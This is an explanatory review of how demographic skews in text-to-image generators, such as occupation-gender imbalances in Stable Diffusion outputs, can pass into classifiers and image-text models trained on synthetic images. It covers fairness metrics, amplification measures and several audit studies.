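# Demographic bias in classifiers trained on AI-generated images: the evidence and the audits

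## How an image generator's skew could reach a classifier

An image classifier is a program that attaches a label to a picture, such as "nurse", "melanoma" or "blond hair". Engineers train one by adjusting a neural network until its answers match the labels on many example pictures. Those examples used to be photographs and scans that people had to gather and label, but many now come from text-to-image models, which turn a written description (a prompt) into a picture. A *generator* is any model that produces images, a *synthetic image* is a picture from a generator rather than a camera or scanner, and a *downstream classifier* is one trained on a dataset that includes synthetic images.

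Generators show some groups of people too rarely and others in stereotyped roles. If a generator draws nearly every doctor as a man, a classifier trained on its output might learn to associate looking male with being a doctor. This isn't certain, because the classifier can also learn from coats, stethoscopes and consulting rooms, and because engineers often train it on real photographs too.

An image generator's skew can enter a classifier's training data when the prompt also supplies the label. In an early experiment, *Is synthetic data from generative models ready for image recognition?*, He, Sun and colleagues (2022) started with the simplest procedure. They wrote a prompt containing a label's name, generated up to a couple of thousand images, and gave them all that label, so nobody had to annotate them. If the label is "doctor" and the prompt leaves sex, age and skin colour open, the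 generator determines how these appear, and every image goes into the dataset as "doctor" whatever the person's apparent sex, age or skin colour.

Generators fill those gaps from their training data, usually huge collections of captioned pictures from the internet. *Operationalizing Fairness in Text-to-Image Models*, a survey by Smith, Thirugnana Sambandham and colleagues (2026), identifies a source of skew at each stage of the process. A text encoder converts the prompt into numbers, and it may already associate "doctor" with men. A second network then uses those numbers to turn random noise into a picture, and it tends to settle on the most probable look for a given word. Most of this happens in a compressed format, and the compression may discard details that were rare in the training data, such as certain skin tones.

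An image generator can also serve as the classifier itself, by finding the prompt under which it best reconstructs a given image. Its bias can then reach the classifications without a synthetic training set. Saravanan, Kocielnik and colleagues (2023) used Stable Diffusion this way in *Exploring Social Bias in Downstream Applications of Text-to-Image Foundation Models*. The model picked a male-dominated job over a female-dominated one for 64% of images of men and 28% of images of women.

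### Why people train on generated images, and how

Collecting photographs by hand is slow and expensive, while a generator produces images and labels together for the price of computing time. Privacy is another reason to use synthetic images, especially in medicine, where a hospital that cannot release its patients' photographs may be able to release synthetic ones. *SoK* (2025), a survey of synthetic image generation, rates every synthetic approach as more private than sharing the real images, but attackers can still sometimes infer which photographs the generator learned from. Li, Kuang and colleagues (2026) showed in *When T2I Synthetic Data Backfires* that mixing synthetic images into a training set does not automatically protect the real images in it.

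Some subjects have hardly been photographed. *Synthetic Data Alone is Enough?* (Feng, Long and colleagues, 2026) covers 103 rare genetic conditions that affect children's faces, a field where datasets often hold only a few pictures per condition. This scarcity makes synthetic images attractive, but it also makes good ones hard to produce. *Limitations of Synthetic Data Generation in Specialized Data-Scarce Domains* (2026) describes generators that either reproduce their few examples with little variation or, when made to vary more, produce anatomically inconsistent pictures.

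Generated images may introduce demographic bias into a classifier, but some researchers use them to make datasets fairer. *Beyond Privacy* (van Breugel and van der Schaar, 2023) lists this among the main uses of synthetic data, which involves generating data for groups that are missing.

In *The Unmet Promise of Synthetic Training Images* (2024), Geng, Hsieh and colleagues trained classifiers on either images generated by Stable Diffusion or relevant real images retrieved from Stable Diffusion's training data. The real images matched or outperformed the synthetic ones throughout. This is a reason not to use a generator by default, although retrieval doesn't help when that data has no images of the subject.

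Engineers train classifiers on generated images in one of three ways. *Synthetic-only* training uses no real images, *mixed* training combines real and synthetic ones, and *pretraining* starts on synthetic images and finishes on real ones. A study by He and colleagues tested versions of all three. When they had no real images of the target categories, they used synthetic ones to adjust the last layer of CLIP, a model already trained on captioned photographs, and accuracy rose by about 4.3 percentage points on average across 17 datasets. Synthetic images still helped when a few real ones were available, though less. Pretraining on synthetic images could outperform pretraining on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. Training from scratch on synthetic images alone worked poorly. A network given 500 of them for each of 100 everyday categories reached 28.7% accuracy, and reaching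 the same accuracy took fewer than 100 real photographs per category.

The training regime determines what a classifier learns from besides the generator's skewed images. If it trains only on synthetic images, no other data offsets the skew. In a mixed set, real photographs dilute the skew. If the classifier is pretrained on synthetic images and then trained on real photographs, the later training may correct the skew.

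### Three faults in a synthetic training set

An image set has a *representation skew* when a group's share of the images differs from its share in a stated reference population. Whether a set is skewed therefore depends on the population chosen. Smith and colleagues distinguish audits that use equal shares as the target from audits that use real-world shares, such as those in labour statistics. In a country where women are 40% of doctors, a set of doctor images with 40% women would pass the second kind of audit and fail the first.

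A classifier is only sometimes less accurate on groups that were rare in its training data. In *When does Subgroup Balance Matter?*, Alloula, Jones and colleagues (2025) took models that had already been trained once and trained them further on eleven datasets of equal size, raising one group's share from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. A chest X-ray model did equally well on old patients whether or not the further training included any. A skin lesion model was almost 10% less accurate on images from one source when the further training included none. Alloula and colleagues attribute the difference to how far apart the groups are in the model's internal representations. If the model encodes old and young lungs in much the same way, what it learns from one carries over to the other. These models had already trained on a random sample of the data, so a network trained from scratch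 on an unbalanced dataset may well be more strongly affected.

An *association skew* is an imbalance in which groups appear with which labels. Women may make up half of a dataset, for example, but appear almost only as nurses. A classifier trained on such data will probably use the group as a cue for the label, which works for most people but fails for those who don't fit the pattern.

Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues (2019) give the standard demonstration, using real photographs, in *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts*. They trained a network to tell blond from dark hair on 162,770 pictures of celebrities, of which only 1,387 showed blond men. Its accuracy was 94.8% on average but 41.1% on the worst group. They then changed the training method to minimise the error of the worst group and to keep the network from fitting its training data perfectly. With the same photographs,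 accuracy on the worst group rose to 86.7% while average accuracy fell by about a point, which shows that the damage from a skewed training set also depends on the training method.

The remaining fault is that images of some groups may be poorer or less varied than images of others. Counting the images in each group won't reveal this. For example, a set may contain 500 images of men in many poses and kinds of lighting, and 500 images of women that are all similar studio portraits. A classifier trained on it would learn from a narrow range of images of women and could misclassify images of women outside that range.

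Adamkiewicz, Moser and colleagues (2026), in *When Pretty Isn't Useful*, found that lost variety is a general problem. They generated images of 200 ImageNet categories with thirteen generators from 2022 to 2025, trained classifiers on each set, and tested them on real photographs. When the prompts held only category names, newer generators produced prettier pictures but worse classifiers, and the pictures from many of the weaker generators covered only a small part of the range of real photographs. Detailed prompts recovered some of the loss. The researchers also compressed and decompressed real photographs with Stable Diffusion, which lowered the accuracy of a classifier trained on them from 73.0% to 70.5%. It is plausible, as Smith and colleagues argue, that the losses fall harder on some groups of people, but these experiments covered object categories in general and did not test that.

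### Doctors and nurses: an invented case

How much an association skew matters depends on how much else there is in the picture. Some invented numbers show this. Let women be 40% of real doctors and 88% of real nurses, but 10% of doctors and 98% of nurses in the generated images. Assume that both training sets hold equal numbers of doctors and nurses, and that the classifier weighs evidence correctly for the data it learned from. For a woman, Bayes' rule then gives

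odds of "doctor" = strength of the other evidence × (women's share of doctors ÷ women's share of nurses).

If a woman's clothing and surroundings are five times as common among doctors as among nurses, a classifier trained on real data would put the odds that she is a doctor rather than a nurse at 5 × 40/88, or about 2.3 to 1. A classifier trained on synthetic data would put them at 5 × 10/98, or about 0.5 to 1.

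| | After real images | After generated images |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of "doctor", evidence 5 to 1 | 69% | 34% |
| Evidence needed for the label "doctor" | 2.2 to 1 | 9.8 to 1 |
| Probability of "doctor", evidence 100 to 1 | 98% | 91% |

The label flips for this woman and every other woman whose evidence lies between 2.2:1 and 9.8:1, but for no woman outside that range. Men have the mirror-image problem, because the evidence needed to label a man a nurse rises from 5:1 to 45:1.

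At 100 to 1, the classifier gives the same answer with slightly lower confidence. If most test pictures are that clear, showing details such as a scrub cap or a name badge, a badly skewed training set will not change accuracy. This is one reason an experiment may find no effect, but the skew could still affect accuracy on blurred or tightly cropped pictures.

Adding real images corrects less of the skew when most of the training images are synthetic. With four synthetic images to each real one, the ratio that Li and colleagues used, women make up 16% of the doctors and 96% of the nurses, and the classifier labels a woman a doctor only if the evidence for "doctor" exceeds 6 to 1. It still labels the woman with evidence of 5 to 1 a nurse. With equal numbers of real and synthetic images, the threshold drops to about 3.7 to 1, and the classifier labels her a doctor again.

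### Inheritance and amplification

A classifier *inherits* a skew if its predictions or errors show a skew that was present in its synthetic training images. A step, either generation or training, *amplifies* a skew if the measured skew is larger after the step than before it. *A Systematic Study of Bias Amplification* (Hall, van der Maaten and colleagues, 2022) measures amplification in the training step by comparing how often a classifier predicts a label for a group with how often the label is true of that group. A value of zero means that the predictions are exactly as skewed as the data, so they may still be skewed. A negative value means that the classifier has reduced the skew.

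In the invented case, about 70% of the women in the real photographs are nurses, compared with about 90% in the generated images. Suppose a classifier trained on the generated images labels 75% of the women in real photographs as nurses. Its output is less skewed than its training set but more skewed than the real photographs. Whether it amplifies the skew therefore depends on the baseline, which should be specified in any claim of amplification.

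Even a well-designed classifier trained on real photographs can amplify bias. *Feature-Wise Bias Amplification* (2018) proves that the best possible classifier may almost always predict one label if the evidence separates the labels poorly. In the example of doctors and nurses, nearly a third of the women are doctors. If no woman's picture had features more than twice as common among female doctors as among female nurses, the ideal classifier trained on representative photographs would still label every woman a nurse.

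Hall and colleagues studied when networks amplify a skew in their training data, using a controlled setting. They sorted small pictures of clothes and objects into two classes at random and inverted the colours more often in one class than in the other, so that inversion stood in for a demographic group. Networks trained on partly skewed sets generally amplified the skew, mainly when inversion was easier to recognise than the class. Very small and very large networks amplified it more than those in between. Gender is often easier to recognise in a portrait than profession, so a classifier trained to tell doctors from nurses may be prone to the same amplification.

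### Measuring the effect

The *group gap* is accuracy on one group minus accuracy on another, often the best group minus the worst. *Worst-group accuracy* is the lowest of the group accuracies. The *standard deviation of accuracy across groups* is the square root of the average squared difference between each group's accuracy and the mean of the group accuracies. Here are three invented classifiers, each tested on four groups.

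| Accuracy on the four groups | Mean | Group gap | Worst group | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90, 90, 90, 70 | 85 | 20 | 70 | 8.7 |
| 94, 94, 76, 76 | 85 | 18 | 76 | 9.0 |
| 70, 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 0 | 70 | 0 |

Which of the top two classifiers is less equal depends on the measure. The bottom one scores perfectly on gap and standard deviation because it is equally bad for everyone. A study that reports one of these numbers without the mean omits how well the classifier performs on average.

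Accuracy also lumps together different mistakes. The *true positive rate* for a group and a label is the share of people in that group who have the label and receive it, and the gap in true positive rate is

gap = P(predicted "surgeon" | woman, surgeon) − P(predicted "surgeon" | man, surgeon).

*Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning* (2016) made equal true positive rates a formal criterion of fairness. In *Bias in Bios*, De-Arteaga, Romanov and colleagues (2019) applied the measure to text classifiers that predicted people's occupations from online biographies, with no synthetic data involved. One classifier recognised 71% of the male surgeons and 54.5% of the female ones, a gap of 16.5 points. Women were 14.6% of the surgeons but only 11.6% of those it correctly identified. An employer using such a tool to search for surgeons would therefore see a higher proportion of men than the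 profession actually has.

A gap alone is therefore weak evidence about the effect of synthetic images. If a classifier trained on generated faces has a gap of eight points, one trained on photographs might have a gap of eight or twelve. For synthetic-only training, the natural comparison is a model trained on the same amount of real data. For mixed training and pretraining, it is the same model trained without the synthetic images.

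Models trained on more images are usually more accurate, whatever the source of the images. *No Free Lunch for Synthetic Images under Data Scarcity Conditions* (2026) therefore compares only models trained on the same number of synthetic samples, but Feng and colleagues compared thousands of synthetic faces with the few real ones available. One network's accuracy rose from 9.9% to 13.3%, while another's fell from 15.9% to 11.5% at best. These results help a clinic with few photographs, but they are weak evidence of how useful one synthetic image is compared with one real image.

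The test images have to be real. A synthetic test set shares the skew of the training set, so a classifier that has learned the skew scores well on it. Among the generated images, "nurse" is the right answer for 66% of the women with evidence of 5 to 1, compared with 31% among the real photographs. Checking that the training set is balanced is not a substitute, because a dataset that seems fair can still produce unfair predictions, as van Breugel and van der Schaar point out. Accuracy also has to be measured separately for each group. *Evaluating Synthetic Skin Lesion Images for Classifier Training* (2026) found that no single quality score for synthetic images served every diagnosis, and recommends measuring the effect class by class on real images held back from training. This is hard for small groups. With 50 test images of a group and an accuracy of 80%, the standard error is about 5.7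 points, so a five-point change in that group's accuracy could easily be chance.

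## What skews the generated images contain

A classifier can inherit only the skews that the generated images contain. Researchers have mostly looked for these skews with prompts that name only an occupation, because governments publish the gender and racial makeup of each occupation.

### Prompts that name only a job

*Easily Accessible Text-to-Image Generation Amplifies Demographic Stereotypes at Large Scale* (Bianchi, Kalluri and colleagues, 2022) set the pattern for later studies. It tested Stable Diffusion within months of the generator's open release in August 2022. The researchers used the prompt "A photo of the face of" followed by one of ten occupations, generated 100 images for each, and compared the gender and racial makeup of the faces with 2021 figures from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. To label the faces, they averaged CLIP's numerical representations of photos of real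 people who had stated their gender and race, which gave one reference point each for male, female, White, Black and Asian. They then gave each generated face the label of the nearest point.

By this measure, 99% of the generated software developers were white, against 56% of real ones in the United States. Every generated nurse, housekeeper and flight attendant was labelled female. American cooks are more likely than American chefs to be white, but most of the generated cooks were non-white and most of the generated chefs were white. The labels are crude. A face that fits none of the three races still gets one of them, and CLIP could have labelled a face female partly because the picture looked like a nurse. Still, labelling errors alone are unlikely to explain results this close to 100%.

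Skews also differ between products. OpenAI's DALL·E produced a mix of skin tones and genders for occupation prompts, which Bianchi and colleagues attribute to safeguards OpenAI had added. But it still produced other stereotypes, such as shabbier houses for African men than for American men.

Generated images were still skewed in 2026. In *Newer Is Not Fairer*, Gupta and Brown (2026) tested four generations of Stable Diffusion on 20 occupations, ten traditionally male and ten traditionally female. Each generator produced 100 images per occupation, 20 for each of five gender-neutral wordings, for a total of 8,000.

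| Generator | Men, all 20 jobs | Average distance from a 50/50 split (points) | Women's shortfall against the US workforce (points) | Faces labelled white |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 77.0% | 28.9 | 27.1 | 56.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 77.3% | 31.5 | 27.6 | 57.1% |
| SDXL | 81.0% | 32.5 | 31.2 | 60.7% |
| Stable Diffusion 3 Medium | 70.1% | 29.1 | 20.4 | 62.0% |

Men make up about half of the US workforce in these jobs when each occupation is weighted equally. The generators drew men far more often, even in jobs that women dominate. Women are 82% of American social workers but were 22% of those that Stable Diffusion 2.1 drew. They are 48% of scientists but were between 1% and 18% of the generated ones. This looks more like a default to drawing men unless the job strongly suggests a woman than an exaggeration of stereotypes.

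Stable Diffusion 3 Medium (2024) reduced the surplus of men, mostly by generating more women in traditionally female jobs. Men made up 45% of its images of those jobs, compared with 66% of SDXL's. Its images of traditionally male jobs changed little, and 98% of its pilots were male, up from 80–88% in earlier versions. Its average distance from an even split is therefore about the same as version 1.5's.

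The newest version, Stable Diffusion 3 Medium, has a smaller representation skew than SDXL, but a classifier trained on its images may be no better for women because its association skew is about as large. Based on Gupta and Brown's totals, women were about 3.5% of SDXL's images of traditionally male jobs and 34.5% of its images of traditionally female ones. For Stable Diffusion 3 Medium the shares were 5% and 55%, and in the workforce they average 20% and 81%. By the Bayes rule from the invented case of doctors and nurses, a classifier that learned the workforce's proportions would need evidence of about 4 to 1 in favour of a traditionally male job before it gave a woman that label. It would need about 10 to 1 after training on SDXL's images and about 11 to 1 after training on Stable Diffusion 3 Medium's.

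These thresholds are rough because they depend on very small shares and on automatic gender labels. The labels came from DeepFace, an attribute classifier, which is a model that estimates apparent gender, race or age from a face. One of the two researchers checked 50 of the labels by eye and agreed with 48. With so small a sample, the true error rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.5% to 14%. Even a 14% error rate could not make an even split look like 76% men, the average across the four generators, but it could easily distort a share of 3.5%.

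Gupta and Brown also made 100 images of five occupations with OpenAI's GPT-image-1. Just over two thirds showed men, compared with 84.5% of the Stable Diffusion images of the same jobs. The test used one prompt wording and 20 images per job, so it is only weak evidence of how commercial generators compare.

A larger survey seems to show more improvement than this, but it measured a different kind of bias. In *Exploring Bias in Over 100 Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Vice, Akhtar and colleagues (2025) tested 103 generators released between August 2022 and December 2024. General-purpose generators became less biased, while those tuned for art and anime became more biased. But the team used prompts naming 100 random objects and counted as bias things like adding unrequested objects or leaving out requested ones, so a generator could score well and still draw every engineer as a man.

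### How much comes from the training data

Comparing generated images with the workforce doesn't show where a skew comes from. If web images already show too few women engineers, the generator may be reproducing them accurately.

Image generators reproduce characteristics of their training data. In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) trained a separate generator on each of three large image collections, then trained a classifier to identify which collection lay behind a generated image. The classifier was right 77.6% of the time, compared with 82.0% for real images and 33.3% for chance. They studied subjects and styles, not social groups. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) examines gender in a collection of captioned web images. It finds that a simple linear model, using how often a gender and a concept appear together in the training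 data, predicts 60–70% of the gender bias in CLIP and Stable Diffusion. The results for race were inconclusive because too few of the pictures paired the concepts with non-white people.

So much of the skew comes from the data. Does the generator add to it? Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, showed that the answer depends heavily on which training images one compares with. They took 62 occupations and made 500 images of each with each of four short prompts, such as "A portrait photo of an attorney", mainly using Stable Diffusion 1.4. From its training data they drew 500 images per occupation whose captions named the job. For each occupation they calculated

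amplification = |G − 50| − |T − 50|,

where G is the percentage of women among the generated images and T the percentage among the training images. Engineers were 25% female in training and 10% female in the output, so their amplification is 40 − 25 = 15 points. The average over all occupations and prompts was 12.57 points, which looks like a generator that makes stereotypes a good deal worse.

People write captions differently from prompts. Captions tend to mention gender when it is unexpected. In the training data, 68% of the captions on images of female mechanics state the gender, compared with 30% for male mechanics. A prompt that says only "mechanic" therefore resembles the captions that omit gender, and fewer of the images with those captions show women. Among training images of engineers, women appear in 40% of those whose captions state a gender and 10% of the rest. Women also appeared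 in 10% of the generated images of engineers.

Seshadri and colleagues then made the comparison fairer in steps:

| Comparison | Average amplification (points) |
|---|---|
| Short prompts, against all captions that name the job | 12.57 |
| Short prompts, against captions that state no gender | 8.66 |
| Short prompts, against captions worded most like them | 6.76 |
| Short prompts, against captions that meet both conditions | 4.35 |
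| Training captions reused as prompts | 0.68 |

The last figure understates the skew the generator adds, because more than half the captions state a gender, and Stable Diffusion draws the stated gender 98% of the time. Among captions that state no gender, amplification was 2.05 points, which is probably the better estimate of what the generator adds when the text is the same. The averages also leave out occupations that leaned male in training and female in the output, or the reverse.

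This is little help to someone building a training set. In the simplest procedure, which He and colleagues started from, the prompt is hardly more than the label. An engineer who uses it gets a dataset with 10% women, the share that goes with gender-free captions, even if the generator is copying its training data faithfully. But the paradox does suggest a different remedy. If the wording of the prompt causes most of the excess, rewording it should remove much of it, for example by adding "female" to half the prompts. Rewording works less well for other traits. When Bianchi and colleagues asked for "a white poor person", they still got mostly dark-skinned faces.

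Small changes in a prompt's wording can matter as much as the choice of generator. In Seshadri and colleagues' images, "A portrait photo of an attorney" produced mostly men, while "A photo of an attorney at work" produced mostly women. Gupta and Brown report that sensitivity to wording has increased, with the average spread between prompts rising from 9.6 points for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to 13.3 for Stable Diffusion 3 Medium. But they had only 20 images per wording. For a job that is 75% male, chance alone would produce a spread of nearly 10 points, so the increase is weak evidence that sensitivity has grown.

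### Guidance and other settings

Even when the texts match, a little amplification remains, and the way the generator samples images is a plausible cause. A diffusion model, such as Stable Diffusion, starts from random noise and removes it in steps. At each step, a network estimates which direction leads towards more probable images. Typical images are more probable, so anything that moves the samples more strongly in that direction should favour the majority.

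Image generators that take no prompt seem to change the shares of attributes very little. In *Bias Analysis in Unconditional Image Generative Models*, Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2025) trained such generators on celebrity photographs with 40 labelled attributes, then compared 10,000 generated images with real ones held back from training. The average change in an attribute's share was as low as 0.71 points for attributes with a clear yes or no, and 3.25 points for those that come in degrees. Part of the larger figure comes from labelling, because the attribute classifier's cutoff for such attributes falls where many images lie, and a slight shift in the images changes many labels.

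Text-to-image models normally do add a pull, called *classifier-free guidance*. At each step the network makes two estimates, one that takes the prompt into account and one that ignores it, and the sampler exaggerates the difference between them:

direction = D(prompt) + w × [D(prompt) − D(no prompt)].

The number w is the strength of the guidance. Because D is the slope of the logarithm of a probability, the formula amounts to favouring images in proportion to

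p(image given the prompt) × [p(image given the prompt) ÷ p(image)]^w.

The formula gives an image more weight if it is more common for this prompt than in general. Suppose 75% of the training images of engineers show men, and men and women are equally common in images of people overall. Men are then 1.5 times as common among engineers as they are overall, and women half as common. With w = 1, the odds of a man become (0.75 × 1.5) to (0.25 × 0.5), or 9 to 1, which means 90% men. With w = 2, they are 27 to 1, or 96%. Real samplers follow this rule only roughly, because they apply the formula separately at every level of noise. Seshadri and colleagues also measured a small amplification with matched texts, which suggests that the effect is weaker in ordinary use than in this example.

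Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues (2026), in *How I Met Your Bias*, kept the trained generator fixed and changed only its sampling settings. They used coloured digits, faces from a collection in which nearly all the "young" faces are female and nearly all the "old" ones male, and Stable Diffusion 2.1 with the prompt "A portrait photo of a lawyer". On the digits and the faces, stronger guidance produced more images that fitted the pattern in the training data. The output was more skewed than the training data with strong guidance, but could be less skewed with weak guidance and few steps.

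The share of men among the generated lawyers also varied with the number of steps, ranging from 94.9% to 98.7% between 6 and 250 steps, so women fell from about one lawyer in 20 to about one in 77. The skew kept growing with more steps even after a score that predicts how much people like an image had stopped improving. Adding fresh random noise during sampling also tended to increase the skew. Roos and colleagues hypothesize that using few, coarse steps causes numerical errors that push some images off the common path, and that added noise moves images onto that path more often than off it. They had no baseline for lawyers in the training data, so the lawyer result shows that settings change the skew but not whether the generator amplified it.

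An audit therefore tests a generator only at particular settings. Gupta and Brown used 30 steps and a guidance scale of 7.5. Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who were generating images to train classifiers, used 50 steps and a scale of 2.0 to keep more variety. The skews Gupta and Brown found may be larger than those in a training set made with the second group's settings.

### Narrow images

Guidance makes generated images match the prompt more closely but reduces their variety. The evidence that this loss of variety harms classifiers comes mainly from Adamkiewicz and colleagues, who measured how far accuracy on real photographs fell when prompts contained only category names. Each generator supplied 500 images per category. The researchers also tested each classifier on new images from the generator that produced its training set.

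| Training images | Accuracy on real photographs | Accuracy on the generator's own images |
|---|---|---|
| Real photographs | 73.0% | – |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 (2022) | 45.5% | 79.6% |
| SDXL (2023) | 30.5% | 83.2% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.0 (2024) | 39.4% | 92.6% |
| Flux-dev (2024) | 19.3% | 95.5% |
| Lumina 2 (2025) | 24.7% | 93.3% |
| Qwen-Image (2025) | 9.9% | 97.9% |

The decline was uneven, since Stable Diffusion 3.0 did better than the older SDXL, but no later generator matched the 2022 model. The gap between accuracy on generated images and accuracy on real photographs also widened. A network trained on Qwen-Image's pictures could classify new pictures from that generator almost perfectly but got only one real photograph in ten right. The categories in the generated images are tidy and well separated, so the network is never trained on the awkward cases that real photographs contain.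 The same pattern appeared in object detection, where the network has to locate things as well as name them.

To find out what had gone wrong, the researchers measured *density* (how tightly the generated images cluster around real ones) and *coverage* (what fraction of real images have a generated one nearby). Many of the worst generators had high density and low coverage. The newer ones often centred the object against a plain or blurred background.

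Fine texture also contributed to the loss, which was greater for a network limited to small patches of the image than for one given only shapes and distances. Detailed prompts did little to improve texture, and they were written by a language model that had been given the real photographs. Someone who generates images for lack of photographs couldn't produce prompts this way.

Adamkiewicz and colleagues did not measure demographic effects, so the falling accuracy is not evidence that newer generators make classifiers less fair. Images in a few of their categories, such as "military uniform" and "academic gown", will often show people, but nobody recorded those people's demographics.

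The loss of variety also appears in images of particular countries, which brings it a little closer to questions about demographic groups. *Where Do Images Come From?* (Basu, Bahl and colleagues, 2026) used prompts such as "photo of a house in India" to generate 250 images with Stable Diffusion 1.3 for each of 20 everyday subjects in each country. It compared them with images of the same subject and country from the web collection that supplied the model's training data. On every continent, *precision* (the share of generated images that fall close to real ones) was moderate to high, while *recall* (the share of real images that fall close to generated ones) was near zero. On a separate measure of variety, the real images scored 2.7 times as high as the generated ones.

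Part of that gap probably comes from framing, because the generated images are often close-ups while web photographs show their subjects in many settings. But the content also narrowed more for some countries than for others. Generated Indian cars were old and battered, although the real pictures showed a wide range of cars. The narrowing was much less noticeable for the United States.

The number of images from a country was only moderately correlated with their variety. Norway has more images than Mexico, but they mostly show mountains and bridges, while Mexico's cover more subjects. The United States, the United Kingdom and Canada supply 48% of the images whose English captions place them in a country, and African countries supply 3.8%. Evening out the number of images per country could still leave a narrow picture of many of them.

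Basu and colleagues studied houses, roads and kitchens, so whether the generated people of each country are as uniform as the generated cars remains to be measured. The studies that counted men and women in generated images did not train classifiers on them, and Adamkiewicz and colleagues trained many classifiers but did not count the people in the images. Generators do produce skewed and narrow images, but these studies don't show whether a classifier trained on such images makes more mistakes about some groups than one trained on photographs. Finding out requires training a classifier on generated images and testing it on real people, group by group.

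## Replacing photographs with generated images in image-and-text training

In *Would Deep Generative Models Amplify Bias in Future Models?* (2024), Chen, Hirota and colleagues replaced growing shares of the photographs in captioned collections with generated images, trained models on each mixture, and tested the models on real photographs of people. They expected bias to grow with the share of generated images. It grew in some tests, shrank in others, and fluctuated without a consistent trend in about half of the tests.

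### Models that learn from captions

These models learn from captions instead of a fixed list of labels. CLIP consists of two networks, one that turns an image into a list of numbers and one that does the same for a text. Training shows both networks a batch of images with their captions and adjusts them until each image's numbers lie close to those of its own caption. For image i, the model's probability for caption j is

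P(caption j | image i) = exp(s(i, j) ÷ t) ÷ sum over all captions k of exp(s(i, k) ÷ t),

where s is the similarity between the two lists of numbers and t sets how sharply the model separates good matches from poor ones. Training raises the probability of the right caption for each image, and of the right image for each caption.

A trained model of this type can classify images without further training. An engineer types "a photo of a doctor" and "a photo of a nurse", and the model picks the text closer to the picture. Skews in the captioned images can therefore affect labels nobody had in mind during training. Chen and colleagues trained their own model using OpenCLIP, an open version of CLIP.

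They also trained two captioning models, which write a sentence describing an image. ClipCap turns CLIP's numerical representation of the image into text. The other, which they call Transformer, joins an image network to a text network and doesn't rely on CLIP.

### Swapping the photographs

OpenCLIP was trained on CC3M, a collection of web pictures paired with the short texts that web pages attach to them. Many of its links have expired, which left 2,772,289 images. The researchers used each caption as a prompt for Stable Diffusion 1.5 to generate a counterpart to each photograph, then replaced 0, 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100% of the photographs at random. They did the same for the captioning models with COCO, a smaller collection with captions that people wrote for the purpose. The captions never changed, so any difference between the models should come from the images. Amplification here means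 that a gap is larger than it was for the same model trained on photographs alone.

Using real captions makes this a mild test of bias amplification, because Seshadri and colleagues found far less amplification with reused training captions than with short prompts that named only a job. The experiment is a good model of training on web data that increasingly includes generated images, but not of training on two thousand images generated from the prompt "a doctor".

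### Five measures of bias

The *retrieval gap* is the difference between groups in how often the model finds the right image for a caption. The model ranks the test images by how well they match the caption, and it succeeds if the right one is among the top five. Chen and colleagues took their demographic labels from *Uncurated Image-Text Datasets* (Garcia, Hirota and colleagues, 2023), for which three online workers labeled each person in part of CC3M by apparent age, gender, skin tone and ethnicity.

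*Self-similarity* is the average similarity between all pairs of images of one group. A model trained on many varied pictures of a group learns to represent them distinctly, but it tends to give similar representations to pictures of a group that was rare in its training data. A high score therefore suggests that the model is worse at distinguishing members of that group.

*Person preference* is the share of a group's faces that match "a photo of a person" better than a more specific text such as "a photo of a white person". It shows which groups are the model's default for "person". According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), Wolfe and Caliskan found that CLIP tends to match only white and male faces with the plain word "person". *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) reports that CLIP matched 33% to 54% of white faces better with the plain text, depending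 on the face collection, and that the share was much lower for other groups in two of the three collections.

*Leakage* is for captions, and *Quantifying Societal Bias Amplification in Image Captioning* (2022) introduced it under the name LIC. The researchers delete the words that give a person's gender or skin tone away, then train a text classifier to guess the group from what remains. If it can guess well, the captions describe the groups differently, perhaps by putting women in kitchens and men on skateboards. People's own captions leak too, so the measure is

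leakage = score on the model's captions − score on the human captions.

Garcia and colleagues scored how well captions revealed gender, where chance is 50. Captions from a ClipCap model scored 76.7 and human captions scored 74.0. The leakage is the difference between the two scores, and zero means that the model adds nothing to the skew in the human captions. Here it was only 2.7 points, although the captions revealed gender quite often.

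*Gender misprediction* is the share of captions that use a word for the wrong gender. A caption that says "a person" counts as correct, so a model can improve its score by mentioning gender less.

### Retrieval: gaps that widened and gaps that closed

The table gives the retrieval scores on the CC3M test photographs. The age gap is the score of the best age group minus that of the worst.

| Generated images in training | Men | Women | Lighter skin | Darker skin | Age gap (points) |
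|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 6.9% | 5.7% | 6.7% | 5.3% | 2.9 |
| 20% | 8.1% | 7.2% | 8.2% | 6.5% | 2.2 |
| 40% | 7.1% | 6.5% | 7.5% | 5.3% | 4.4 |
| 60% | 7.1% | 7.1% | 7.7% | 6.4% | 4.3 |
| 80% | 6.6% | 6.2% | 7.1% | 5.8% | 6.0 |
| 100% | 5.1% | 5.1% | 5.7% | 3.7% | 4.9 |

Replacing all the photographs with generated images shrank the gender gap from 1.2 points to zero, which Chen and colleagues count as bias mitigation. Women's score fell from 5.7% to 5.1%, and the gap closed because men's score fell further. When generated images made up 20% to 80% of the training set, women's scores were always higher than with photographs alone, and darker-skinned people's scores were never lower.

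The skin-tone gap stayed between 1.3 and 2.2 points, and Chen and colleagues describe it as unaffected. In relative terms, it appears wider after the switch to generated images. The model trained on photographs found the right image of a darker-skinned person 79% as often as that of a lighter-skinned person, and the model trained only on generated images did so 65% as often. However, there were only 318 test images of darker-skinned people, so the drop amounts to about five images. On the COCO test photographs, the same switch moved darker-skinned people from 0.9 points behind to 1.2 points ahead.

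The age gap is the one clear case of amplification in retrieval. The model did best on older people and children, who are rare in the test set, and worst on adults, who are common. As generated images replaced the photographs, the score for adults fell from 6.3% to 4.2%, while the score for people over 64 started and ended at 9.1%. Garcia and colleagues had already found the same order in the original CLIP, which put the right caption first for 44.5% of images of seniors and 27.3% of images of adults. Perhaps captions mention age mainly when someone is old or very young, which would give both the generator and the model more information about those groups. Garcia and colleagues suggest something similar for skin tone, which captions usually leave out when it is light. Only 128 of the test images show seniors, so a single image changes their score by 0.8 points.

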